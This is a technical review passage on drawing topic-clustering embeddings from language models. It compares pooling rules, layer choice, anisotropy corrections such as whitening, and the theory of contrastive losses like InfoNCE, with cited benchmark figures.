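| Position-weighted mean, last layer | 17.9 | 11.2 |
| Mean hidden state, selected layers | 16.4 | 13.1 |
| Repeated input | 23.9 | – |
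| "In one word" prompt | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Eight different prompts combined | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Mean value vector, all layers | 28.8 | 24.0 |
| Mean value vector, selected layers | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| "In one word" prompt, last token's attention output, selected layers | 27.8 | 37.8 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning, mean hidden state | 34.1 | 34.9 |

With the same layers selected, value vectors beat hidden states by about 15 points in both networks. A value vector is a linear function of the rescaled hidden state below it, so it can't hold any information that this state lacks, and the gain must come from changes in the distances between texts. Some of the gain may come from the rescaling alone. In the middle layers of many next-token models, the first token's state is far longer than the others and nearly the same for every text. Averaging divides this long vector by the number of tokens, so two texts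 can end up far apart because one has five tokens and the other ten. Averaging the rescaled hidden states without applying W would show how much this matters.

The selected layers have a small advantage because Zhang and colleagues chose them by their scores on labelled data, including other bioRxiv and medRxiv clustering sets. The all-layer version involves no such choice and still beats the plain hidden states by a wide margin.

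The highest score without training comes from the attention output, the term that attention adds to the hidden state in each layer. Under the one-word prompt, the last token's attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors from the whole input, multiplied by another learned matrix. For Qwen-3 8B it scored 37.8, three points above the same network after contrastive fine-tuning on a million examples. Alibaba's dedicated Qwen3-Embedding-8B averages 49.5 on these datasets, so extracting a better vector closed about two thirds of the gap between the raw last-token state and a dedicated embedding model. On Llama-2 the same vector scored only 27.8. Fine-tuning makes the choice of vector less important, as it did for Roth and colleagues. After fine-tuning, value vectors and hidden states scored within a point of each other on clustering.

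Repetition and the one-word prompt both look useful in this table, although neither helped clustering in the tests on Mistral. Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Plain pooling scores above 34 for Mistral but below 18 here, so it is easier to improve on here. All three datasets in the table also consist of titles, some only a few tokens long, which leaves few vectors to average. Roth and colleagues' figures fit this explanation, since the one-word prompt raised last-token pooling by 10 points but still left it below the plain mean. For longer texts, a prompt has to beat mean pooling to be useful.

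Another option is to have the model continue the text and pool the hidden states of the tokens it generates. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B image captions with the instruction to imagine the scene, and had it generate 128 tokens. They clustered the captions with k-means and compared these clusters with a vision model's clusters of the images. The mean over generated tokens reached an ARI of 0.095, against 0.040 for the mean over the caption and 0.045 for the caption's last token. The last generated token scored 0.006, which is unsurprising because the 128-token limit cuts the text off at an arbitrary point. All of these scores are low, and image clusters are not topics, but the result shows that the mean over an input is not always better than its last token. Generating 128 tokens also takes far more compute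 than processing a caption once.

### Which layer to use

If the last layer specialises in predicting the next token, an earlier layer may produce better vectors. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several networks on 32 MTEB tasks. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points across networks, and the best layer was often near the middle.

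A comparison with image models supports the idea that next-item prediction causes the peak in the middle layers. Four vision networks trained on other tasks became steadily more accurate towards the last layer. A fifth, trained to predict the next patch of an image, was most accurate in its middle layers, as the language models were. However, Wang and colleagues found that middle layers were best for the tokens of a prompt but late layers were best for generated tokens, and they don't explain the difference.

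Only six of the 32 tasks are clustering tasks, so clustering could follow a different pattern without changing the averages much. Zhang and colleagues report clustering scores by depth, though for value vectors. Averaged over the three datasets, Llama-2's value vectors scored 22.4 from the first half of the network, 30.5 from the layers between 50% and 85% of the depth, and 28.4 from the last 15%. The later middle layers scored best, but the final layers were only about two points lower.

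The best layer also depends on the pooling rule. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, most of them BERT-like, and recorded where accuracy peaked. With mean pooling, the peak fell in the first third of the network in 61.1% of cases. With the state of the special token at the front, it fell in the last third in 66.8%. These percentages cover different tasks because mean pooling was used only in the classification tests, but the contrast also holds within classification. A layer in the first third came within one point of the best in 83.2% of the mean-pooled classification cases, compared with 20.6% of those using the front token. The front token has to gather information from the rest of the text over many layers, while an average can use what the separate tokens already contain.

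Training as an embedding model also changes which layer works best. When Batra and colleagues represented a text by its first or last token, contrastively trained sentence models performed best near the last layer, which is consistent with a loss applied to the network's final output. With mean pooling, even these models tended to perform best at an early layer.

None of this evidence comes from clustering, and high probe accuracy in a layer doesn't guarantee that distances there are useful. The study also tested GPT-style models only on multiple-choice questions. It is good evidence against a fixed rule such as "always use the last layer" or "always use the middle", but not for choosing any particular layer for topic clustering.

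### Choosing a layer without labels

V-measure requires labels, so people who cluster unlabelled texts can't use it to choose a layer. Skean and colleagues propose measures that need only the texts. For one measure, they make two corrupted copies of each text, with random typing errors and split words, and check in each layer whether the two copies lie closer to each other than to copies of other texts. In Pythia-410M, a small next-token model, measures of this kind closely tracked the average task score across layers. For BERT, different measures from the same set worked best, so the choice of measure is also uncertain.

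Batra and colleagues combine several properties of each layer's vectors into one index. Its most important ingredient is the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i)),

where p(i) is the share of direction i in the total spread of the vectors, measured by singular values. If k directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is k. The index also favours layers about 80% of the way through the network. On BERT-like models, the layer with the highest index beat the last layer by 1.20 points on average, out of a possible 3.00. On GPT-style models the gain was 0.11 points.

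Such measures can rule out layers in which noise dominates, but they can't distinguish a layer organised by topic from one organised by style, and better formulas won't fix this. If we exchange the topic and style columns in the four-text example, k-means now groups the texts by topic, but the effective rank and every other measure of the vectors' overall shape stay the same. Adding typing errors to the texts doesn't help either, because a corrupted medical abstract is still both medical and an abstract.

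To do that, one needs pairs of texts that share a topic but differ in style, such as the titles and abstracts of papers, which many collections contain. For each layer, one can compute vectors for a thousand titles and their abstracts, find the abstract nearest to each title, and count how often it is the right one. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on long documents, using the first part of each to search for the second. Averaged hidden states did best in the earliest layers, then got worse quickly and recovered only in part, while value vectors improved steadily with depth. The two parts of a document share style and many rare words as well as a topic, which may be why the earliest hidden states did so well. Titles and abstracts differ more in form, but they also share words, and a layer's vectors can match them on details much narrower than a topic. For this reason, the layer that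 scores best should be compared with a band of layers between 50% and 85% of the depth, by reading a few dozen texts from each set of clusters before choosing.

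## Correcting the geometry without training

After choosing a layer and a pooling rule, one can still transform the vectors before clustering them, usually to correct anisotropy. Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, which gives even unrelated texts a high cosine similarity. The corrections take little computation and need no labels. They often make cosine similarities between raw states more useful, but they improve topic clusters less, and the most thorough correction can destroy existing clusters.

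### Anisotropy and its suspected causes

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) gives the average cosine similarity among 2,000 randomly sampled vectors from several models. It was 0.06 for word2vec and 0.19 for GloVe, but 0.82 for BERT, 0.95 for RoBERTa and 0.997 for GPT-2.

Such high averages come from a shared offset. If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine similarity of two vectors drawn at random equals the squared length of their mean. Embedding models can have a large offset too, so an offset alone can't explain why raw states cluster worse. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) reports mean vectors with lengths from 0.19 to 0.86 across 38 embedding models. For one of them, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the length was 0.85, so two random sentences have an average similarity of about 0.72.

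Anisotropy also refers to a second property, the concentration of variance in a few directions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the share of total variance in the coordinate that varies most. In GPT-2, that coordinate, one of 768, held 41%. The share was above 1% in eight of nine plain language models, but in only one of ten embedding models. Concentration of variance therefore separates the two kinds of model fairly well, and unlike a shared offset, it affects Euclidean distances.

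Researchers disagree about the causes. One hypothesis involves word frequency. A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so training keeps pushing its vector away from the component that hidden states share. An offset c shared by all states adds c · v(w) to the score h · v(w) of token w in every text, which could make common words more probable regardless of topic. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, list other possible causes, including the attention mechanism and AdamW, a widely used training algorithm.

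The very large coordinates may also have a function. As Parupudi recounts, Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that removing them from BERT harms the model, and later work linked them to word frequency. Timkey and van Schijndel called them "rogue dimensions" because they dominate cosine similarity and obscure what the other coordinates contain.

### Four corrections

Write x for the vector of a text, μ for the mean over the collection, and s(j) for the standard deviation of coordinate j. PCA gives directions u(1), u(2) and so on, ordered by variance, with λ(i) the variance along u(i). The four common corrections are

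centring: y = x − μ,

standardising: y(j) = (x(j) − μ(j)) / s(j),

removing the top D components: y = (x − μ) − Σ [u(i) · (x − μ)] u(i), summed over i = 1 to D,

whitening: y(i) = u(i) · (x − μ) / √λ(i).

Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1. Whitening does the same for every direction, which removes all correlations between coordinates. The two most common versions, PCA and ZCA whitening, differ only by a rotation, so they give the same distances and cosines.

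Researchers began applying these methods to BERT in work on sentence similarity. In 2020 Li and colleagues proposed BERT-flow, which trains an invertible network to map BERT's sentence vectors onto an even, bell-shaped distribution. According to *REZE* (2026), two groups showed a year later that plain whitening, which needs no training, also makes the vectors much more isotropic. *WhiteningBERT* (2021), from one of those groups, reported a higher average correlation with human similarity ratings after whitening.

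### The four-text example after each correction

| Vectors | Cosine, same style only | Cosine, same topic only | Cosine, neither shared | K-means, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.951 | Style |
| Centred | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 | Style |
| Standardised or whitened | 0 | 0 | −1 | Tie |
| Top component removed | −1 | 1 | −1 | Topic |

Centring spreads the cosines from a narrow band to a range of −1 to 0.8. It can't change the result of Euclidean k-means on its own, because subtracting the same vector from every text leaves the distances between them unchanged. Scaling the centred vectors to length 1 can change the result, because the texts then differ only in their direction from the mean. In this example all four texts are equally far from the mean, so scaling doesn't change the clusters either.

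We drop the offset coordinate, which has no variance to rescale, and whitening then turns the four points into the corners of a square. The topic grouping and the style grouping now both have a within-cluster sum of squares of 4, so the choice between them depends on chance.

Standardising produces the same square, but only because topic and style each have their own coordinate. If we rotate the vectors by 45 degrees, each coordinate mixes topic and style, and both coordinates have a variance of 5. Standardising then divides them by the same number and leaves style dominant, while whitening still gives a square. In real hidden states, most properties span many coordinates, so standardising mainly corrects rogue dimensions.

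Removing the top component deletes style and leaves topic, but only because style was the larger difference. If the topic values were 3 and −3 and the style values 1 and −1, the same step would delete topic and leave k-means to group by style. Without centring, the top component would be the offset, and removing it would leave style dominant. In real embedding models, Ren and colleagues found that the top component without centring was almost exactly the mean direction in four of the five models they examined. After centring, it was nearly at right angles to the mean direction in three of them.

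There is evidence that the top component can encode either style or topic. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing it at the twelfth layer of a language model made the model drop its usual response format and answer directly. But *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), which studies scientific abstracts, associates the leading components with broad subject matter, such as whether a passage is about physics. Abstracts all have much the same style, so their top components are more likely to reflect topic. People who remove components from an unlabelled collection should therefore first read some of the texts that score highest and lowest on each one.

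### Does anisotropy harm clustering?

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, tested this directly on five collections.

| Collection | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| classic3 | 3,891 | 3 |
| classic4 | 7,095 | 4 |
| BBC news | 2,225 | 5 |
| AG-news | 8,000 | 4 |
| DBPedia | 12,000 | 14 |

They took hidden states from BERT and RoBERTa, either from the last layer or averaged over all layers. They compared the raw vectors with ten-dimensional versions made by PCA, PCA with whitening, and UMAP, which is designed to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours. They clustered each version with ordinary k-means and with spherical k-means, which uses cosine similarity, and scored the results by ARI and normalised mutual information, a close relative of V-measure.

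This gave 80 combinations of model, layer choice, collection and transformation. The correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. This suggests that anisotropy was not what made the raw vectors cluster poorly. Whitened PCA produced by far the most isotropic vectors and improved clustering, but UMAP improved it more while usually making the vectors less isotropic than the raw ones. In one case that Ait-Saada and Nadif illustrate, the raw vectors had an isotropy of 0.5 and a clustering score of 0.2. One transformation raised these to 0.88 and 0.58, while another lowered isotropy to 0.13 and raised the clustering score to 0.73.

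Arithmetic explains part of this result. One of the isotropy measures is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, which depends heavily on the shared offset, and that offset has no effect on ordinary k-means. However, low isotropy also did no visible harm to spherical k-means, which does use cosines.

Whitening still helped, so something other than isotropy itself must explain the gain. One plausible explanation is that whitening changes which splits k-means favours. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1. If the texts form two tight, equal groups along a direction, splitting them there removes nearly all of that variance from the within-cluster sum. If the texts are normally distributed along it, the best split removes only 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. K-means therefore favours directions along which the texts form groups over those that merely varied a lot before whitening,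 though the groups may reflect style rather than topic.

With ten whitened directions, splitting the data between tight groups lowers the total squared distance by 10%, while splitting it along a bell-shaped direction lowers it by 6.4%. With all 768 directions of BERT-base whitened, the reductions are only 0.13% and 0.08%, so k-means can easily get stuck in a meaningless grouping that scores almost as well. Ait-Saada and Nadif's result for ten whitened components therefore doesn't support whitening the full vectors.

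Isotropy is also a poor predictor of language modelling performance. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, varying the batch size, learning rate and other settings. No geometric measure they tried, including isotropy, reliably predicted performance. They did not test clustering and mainly studied the vocabulary vectors, but they found that measures of final-layer states predicted performance no better.

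### The conflict between isotropy and tight clusters

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that strict isotropy and well-defined clusters are incompatible. They measure isotropy with IsoScore, which is highest when all principal directions have the same variance. Because the variance along a direction is proportional to the sum of squared differences over all pairs of texts, they reason that maximising isotropy means maximising the distances between all pairs. A high silhouette score, however, needs short distances between texts in the same cluster, so the two aims would be compatible only if no two texts shared a label.

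As they acknowledge, this derivation leaves out the denominator that makes IsoScore independent of scale. This gap is serious because doubling every vector quadruples all squared distances without changing the IsoScore. The whitened four-text example is a counterexample. If each corner of the square stands for 25 nearly identical texts, the two directions have equal variance, but the texts still form four tight clusters.

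The centres of k clusters span at most k − 1 dimensions, so if all d dimensions have equal variance, differences between clusters can account for at most (k − 1)/d of the total. For 20 topics in 768 dimensions, that is at most 2.5%, and at least 97.5% comes from differences between texts on the same topic. For 20 topics in ten dimensions, there is no such limit.

Mickus and colleagues also adjusted Sentence-BERT and word2vec vectors directly, over 1,000 steps, so that a linear classifier could predict their labels better. The silhouette score rose and IsoScore fell. The correlation between the two was −0.808 for the sentiment of film reviews, −0.878 for logical relations between sentences, −0.947 for parts of speech and −0.978 for broad categories of word meaning. On eight further language tasks, with three sentence models, it was always below −0.838.

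These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly. The conditions are also idealised, since each vector could move freely, whereas a real model computes all its vectors with the same network. The scores cover only the training texts, and Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled what happens on new texts or with deeper classifiers.

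Evidence from working embedding models supports the same conclusion. Some of these models accept a prompt that names the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) compared the vectors that different prompts produce for the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts. For gte-Qwen2, the average IsoScore was 0.078 with prompts for sentence similarity but 0.006 with prompts for clustering. The clustering vectors were also highly redundant, since keeping just the first 128 of their 3,584 numbers lowered the clustering score by only about 0.8 points.

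Averaged states from the larger BERT had an IsoScore of 0.097, about 17 times that of gte-Qwen2's clustering vectors. Larger models tend to score lower, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the result is evidence against the idea that BERT clusters poorly because it is not isotropic enough.

### Why sentence similarity benefits more

The best evidence for correcting anisotropy comes from tests on pairs of sentences. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on seven such datasets, which covered graded similarity, paraphrase and logical inference. On the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the labels, and the best alternative measure added 0.055. On the ten models without a dominant coordinate, the best alternative added only 0.001. The most successful alternative replaces each coordinate with its rank within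 the vector, which limits how much one very large value can affect the similarity.

Parupudi then removed the top ten principal components. On the nine models with a dominant coordinate, cosine similarity rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. On the other ten models, removing the top components lowered cosine similarity by 0.014, presumably because those components held useful information. These models had started at 0.602, so the correction to the first nine closed about a third of the initial difference between the groups.

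In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024), whitening likewise improved similarity scores for raw BERT and LLaMA vectors but not for models fine-tuned as embedding models. PCA whitening lowered the score of SimCSE, a contrastively trained model, from 76.25 to 68.55 in *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023).

Similarity tests measure how well the vectors rank sentence pairs by degree of similarity, and the two sentences in a pair often share a topic. "The drug lowers blood pressure" should be closer to a paraphrase than to "The drug raises blood pressure", and the difference may lie in directions with little variance, which whitening amplifies. In topic clustering, that difference is noise because all three sentences belong in the same cluster.

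This makes it risky to infer anything about clustering from similarity scores. *Just Rank* (2022) found that whitening methods usually fail to help on other tasks and sometimes hurt, and suggested that they overfit to similarity tests. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening lowered average classification accuracy for all eight models they tested, including drops from 79.47% to 76.28% for BERT and from 81.45% to 66.24% for LLaMA.

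### How much of the gap the corrections close

*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2024) gives the most direct figures for individual corrections, which it applied to BERT's averaged states before clustering short texts. The clustering accuracy on one of its six collections was as follows.

| Correction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2 |
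| Scaling to length 1 | 85.6 |
| Standardising | 81.3 |
| Whitening, fitted on the same texts | 31.3 |
| Whitening, fitted on Wikitext | 72.7 |

Scaling each vector to length 1, the simplest step, raised the score by 4.4 points, and standardising didn't raise it at all. Full whitening lowered the score almost to the 28.0% that Stankevičius and Lukoševičius obtained by giving every token a random vector, which is consistent with the arithmetic for 768 directions of equal variance. Fitting the whitening on Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, did much less damage. This is probably because a collection with a few sharply different topics varies more than Wikipedia along the directions that separate those topics, so these directions keep some of their extra variance.

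Whitening does even more damage when there are few texts. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) explains that fitting whitening on the same texts it transforms makes the average squared length of the vectors equal the number of dimensions, whatever the texts are about. With just one more text than there are dimensions, every pair of texts ends up the same distance apart, so no clusters remain. Forooghi and colleagues' results for LLaMA, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, suggest that this happens in practice. Whitening cut accuracy from 90.36% to 60.80% on a two-label dataset of 3,777 samples, but only from 96.55% to 86.67% on one with 10,002 samples.

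Vectors from embedding models gain little from these corrections. Ren and colleagues tested eight modifications on five such models, using several hundred varied benchmark tasks. Removing the mean direction or up to three top components changed the average score by less than one point, while full whitening lowered it for every model, by 0.64 to 5.18 points.

For raw states, centring closes none of the gap under ordinary k-means, and scaling to length 1 may close a few points of it. Ait-Saada and Nadif found that whitening a small number of components can help much more, but their collections have between 3 and 14 broad categories. Neither they nor Stankevičius and Lukoševičius compared corrected raw states with a contrastively trained model on topics as fine as those in Twenty Newsgroups, so the share of the gap that corrections close on such topics is unknown. It is probably well below the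 two thirds that Zhang and colleagues closed for Qwen-3 8B by combining a prompt with attention outputs, because rescaling directions can't separate topic from style when both contribute to the same large components.

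## What a contrastive loss rewards

Contrastive training uses positive pairs to mark topic as relevant and style as noise, a distinction that raw vectors alone don't provide. If a medical abstract and a medical chat form a pair, the network has to give them similar vectors despite their different styles, while keeping both apart from other texts.

### The InfoNCE loss

Most embedding models today use a loss called InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Training takes a batch of N positive pairs at a time. Write e(i) for the vector of the first text in pair i, and e⁺(i) for the vector of its partner. The loss for text i is

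L(i) = −log [ exp(cos(e(i), e⁺(i)) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(e(i), e⁺(j)) / τ) ],

where cos is cosine similarity, τ is a positive number called the temperature, and the sum runs over all N partners in the batch, from j = 1 to N. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of N candidates, if better matches are more likely to be picked. A perfect choice gives a loss of 0, and a random guess gives log N. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

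For each text, the partners of the other texts in the batch act as wrong answers, or negatives. These in-batch negatives add almost no computation, because the network already computes their vectors for their own pairs. A batch of 32 gives each text 31 random negatives. With 20 equally common topics, one or two of these negatives will share the text's topic, and the loss pushes them away along with the rest.

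The temperature determines how much a difference in cosine matters. If one candidate's cosine is 0.1 higher than another's, it is 1.2 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of 0.5, but 7.4 times as likely at 0.05. Cosines ignore the length of the vectors. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) points out that without this restriction, a network could make these probabilities arbitrarily sharp by scaling up every vector.

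### The four-text example under InfoNCE

After centring, the medical abstract has a topic value of 1 and a style value of 3. Suppose its partner is the medical chat, and the two law texts are the negatives. The table shows the loss for the medical abstract at a temperature of 0.5 as the style values shrink from 3 and −3 towards 0. The abstract's cosine with the law chat, which shares neither topic nor style, is always −1.

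| Size of style value | Cosine with medical chat | Cosine with law abstract | Loss | K-means, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 3.27 | Style |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0.06 | Topic |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.04 | Topic |

A random guess among three candidates would give a loss of 1.10. The original vectors do much worse than chance because their distances favour the law abstract, which is the wrong answer for these pairs.

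Training pushes down the cosine with each negative in proportion to the probability of picking that negative. For the original vectors, this probability is 94% for the law abstract and 3% for the law chat, so nearly all the push is against the text that shares only the style. Training also raises the cosine with the text that shares only the topic. Shrinking style relative to topic lowers the first cosine and raises the second.

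Once topic dominates, reducing style further barely lowers the loss. Cutting the style values from 0.3 to 0 lowers it by only 0.02. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss would already be about 0.015 with style values of 0.9, when topic only slightly outweighs style. Training can therefore change which property dominates the distances without removing the other, and a linear probe may still find style in the trained vectors.

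Nothing in the formula favours topic. If the medical abstract were paired with the law abstract, the original vectors would already have a loss of just 0.07, and training would mostly preserve the grouping by style.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola describe the two pressures as alignment and uniformity. For a network f that turns texts into vectors of length 1, they measure

alignment = average of ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² over positive pairs,

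uniformity = log of the average of exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²) over random pairs,

where t is a positive constant. (Their definition of alignment also allows other powers of the distance.) Lower is better for both. Alignment is 0 when the two members of every pair have the same vector. Uniformity is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly. The exponential is important here because the average squared distance alone can't detect an even spread: it is highest whenever the mean vector is zero, even if half the texts sit at one point and half at the opposite point.

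Wang and Isola proved that InfoNCE combines these two aims when there are many negatives. With M negatives per text, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ) × E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[ log E[exp(f(x) · f(y) / τ)] ],

where E stands for an average and y is a random text. Only perfect alignment minimises the first term. A perfectly even spread minimises the second, if the network can produce one. They also trained networks on the two measures directly, without InfoNCE, and got vectors that worked as well or better on image and language tasks. This is good evidence that the two measures capture most of what the loss does.

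Whether a contrastive loss produces topic clusters depends on which texts can form pairs, because the loss also rewards an even spread, and perfectly even vectors have no clusters. If any two texts on a topic can be a pair, perfect alignment places the whole topic at a single point, and the pressure towards uniformity can only move the points for different topics apart. K-means can then separate the topics easily. If every text is paired only with itself, alignment doesn't constrain how different texts relate, so a sufficiently flexible network could spread them evenly and leave no topic clusters. Real networks are unlikely to reach that extreme because they tend to give similar texts similar vectors.

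### Why passages from one document can yield topics

Training pairs are often two passages from the same document. Nobody has labelled their topics, yet the best possible scores for these pairs depend on topic. The explanation starts with a result from van den Oord and colleagues.

Take a passage x and N candidates. One candidate is x's true partner, and the others are random passages. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given candidate x′ is the partner is proportional to

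r(x, x′) = p(x, x′) / (p(x) p(x′)),

where p(x, x′) is the probability of x and x′ occurring as a pair, and p(x) p(x′) is the probability of drawing both independently. InfoNCE is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these true ones. The best score cos/τ is therefore log r(x, x′), plus a constant that is the same for all candidates.

Now suppose that each document has one topic k, and that its passages are independent of each other once the topic is known. Then

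p(x, x′) = Σ p(k) p(x|k) p(x′|k),

summed over topics. Bayes' rule gives p(x|k) = p(k|x) p(x) / p(k), and the same for x′. Substituting these and dividing by p(x) p(x′) leaves

r(x, x′) = Σ p(k|x) p(k|x′) / p(k).

The words of the passages now matter only as evidence of the topic. If there are two equally likely topics and each passage indicates its own with 90% certainty, the ratio is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.64 for two passages on the same topic and (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.36 for two on different topics. Passages from different documents on one topic therefore get a high score even if training never pairs them. Same-topic negatives don't prevent this, because the ratio already accounts for how often they turn up by chance.

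The weak point is the assumption of independence. Two passages from one document also share names, events and an author, so the true ratio rewards much narrower matches than topic. They also share a style. If topic and style are independent, and a passage's evidence about one says nothing about the other, the ratio is the product of a topic factor and a style factor. Suppose there are two equally common styles, which a passage reveals with 99% certainty:

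| Passages share | Topic factor | Style factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and style | 1.64 | 1.96 | 3.22 |
| Topic only | 1.64 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Style only | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The ratio is about eleven times as high for passages that share only their style as for passages that share only their topic. A network trained on such pairs would learn to group this collection by style, because style is easier to recognise.

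Using negatives that all have the same style as x can correct this, because style then no longer helps to identify the partner and the style factor drops out of the ratio. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this kind of change with speech. They trained a network to recognise which snippet of sound came next in a recording, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from its vectors. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mix of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. With mixed speakers, the voice alone was often enough to identify the right snippet, so training presumably rewarded the network less for encoding what the person was saying.

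The temperature also limits how well cosines can match these ratios. At 0.5, the scores range from −2 to 2, so the largest ratio can be only about 55 times the smallest. Two passages that share a rare name may need a much larger ratio. At 0.05, the range is wide enough, but a cosine gap of only 0.08 can express the difference between 1.64 and 0.36. Because the loss depends only on the gaps between cosines, this may be one reason some good embedding models still give unrelated texts high cosines.

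Van den Oord and colleagues also interpreted their loss, InfoNCE, as a way to maximise mutual information, the amount that one member of a pair reveals about the other. They showed that log N − L is a lower bound on mutual information. But *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) showed that InfoNCE does not estimate mutual information consistently. The paper's corrected loss does, and it gave better estimates but no better representations. The ratio is a better basis than a total amount of information for explaining topic clusters, because only the ratio specifies which texts should be close together.

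### From the ratio to a theorem about topics

Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020) turned this argument into a formal result in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*. They assume that documents follow a topic model in which word order doesn't matter. Each document has its own mixture of K topics, and to generate each word, the model draws a topic from that mixture and then draws a word from that topic.

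The method cuts documents in half and trains a function f to output 1 for two halves of the same document and 0 for halves of different documents. The loss is squared error rather than InfoNCE, but the best f contains the same ratio r, since f / (1 − f) = r. The method then chooses M reference documents, called landmarks, and describes each new document by its M ratios with them.

If each document has just one topic, its ratio with a landmark l is

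r(x, l) = Σ p(k|x) p(l|k) / p(l).

This is a weighted sum of the document's topic probabilities, with weights that depend only on the landmark. If the landmarks are varied enough, a fixed linear formula recovers the K probabilities from the M sums.

For mixtures of topics, the theorem needs two more assumptions. Every topic must have an anchor word, which occurs in no other topic, and some documents must mix all the topics. With some set of landmarks, a linear function can then recover the expected share of each topic and the expected products of shares. For 20 topics, 21 landmarks are enough for the shares and 231 for products of two shares. A further theorem covers imperfect training. If f is close to the best function and there are enough suitable landmarks, linear predictions from the ratios are also close to correct. The bound on their error contains the factor 1 / (1 − f_max)⁴, where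 f_max is the highest output allowed, so an f_max of 0.9 multiplies the bound by 10,000. Tosh and colleagues say this dependence is probably not tight.

Their simulations suggest that training can get close enough in practice. They generated documents of about 30 words from 20 artificial topics and checked whether the recovered probabilities identified the right topic. Accuracy was high when the topics had distinct vocabularies and fell as the topics became more alike, but a larger network or more documents partly restored it. On real news articles, they trained a version that used the network's vectors directly, without landmarks. A linear classifier with few labels did much better on these vectors than on word counts or LDA topics, and slightly better than on averaged word2vec vectors. Its accuracy rose steadily as the contrastive loss fell.

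These results concern what a linear classifier can recover, but k-means needs distances to reflect topic. When each document has a single topic and is long enough to make that topic nearly certain, all documents on a topic have almost the same M ratios, so they form a tight cluster. But the topic model doesn't represent style separately, so the theorem leaves out the main reason k-means fails on the four-text example.

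### The spectral view

Another analysis of contrastive learning treats the texts as points in a network, where the strength of the link between two texts is the probability that training pairs them. Spectral clustering, an older method, looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It computes the leading eigenvectors of the table of link strengths, which are the patterns that account for most of the table. In this analysis, contrastive training approximates the same calculation.

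The connection is exact for a squared version of the loss, the spectral contrastive loss:

−2 × E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(y))²].

Apart from a constant, this loss equals the average squared difference between f(x) · f(y) and the ratio r(x, y) over independently drawn texts. It is therefore lowest when the dot products match the table of ratios. If the vectors have too few coordinates to match the whole table, the best vectors capture only its strongest patterns.

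Suppose that training draws a passage from each of the four texts and pairs it with another passage from the same text in 50% of cases, a passage from the text with the same topic but the other style in 40%, from the text with the same style but the other topic in 8%, and from the remaining text in 2%. Pairs then agree on topic 90% of the time and on style 58% of the time. In the best vectors, the variance of each property equals the share of pairs that agree on it minus the share that disagree, which is 0.80 for topic (90% − 10%) and 0.16 for style (58% − 42%). A third pattern, which groups each text with the one that differs in both topic and style, accounts for the remaining 0.04. Topic now accounts for 80% of the variance, so k-means groups by topic. The vectors also have a constant coordinate, which, like the shared offset, doesn't affect k-means.

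One in ten pairs in this example joins texts on different topics, but the embeddings can still cluster by topic as long as the pairs agree on topic more reliably than on anything else. Indirect links also help. If training pairs text A with B and B with C, but never A with C, pulling each pair together still tends to bring A and C closer.

These percentages don't carry over exactly to InfoNCE, because it is not a squared loss and the scores that minimize it are logarithms of the ratios rather than the ratios themselves. Properties that paired texts reliably share should still gain variance relative to those on which they often differ.

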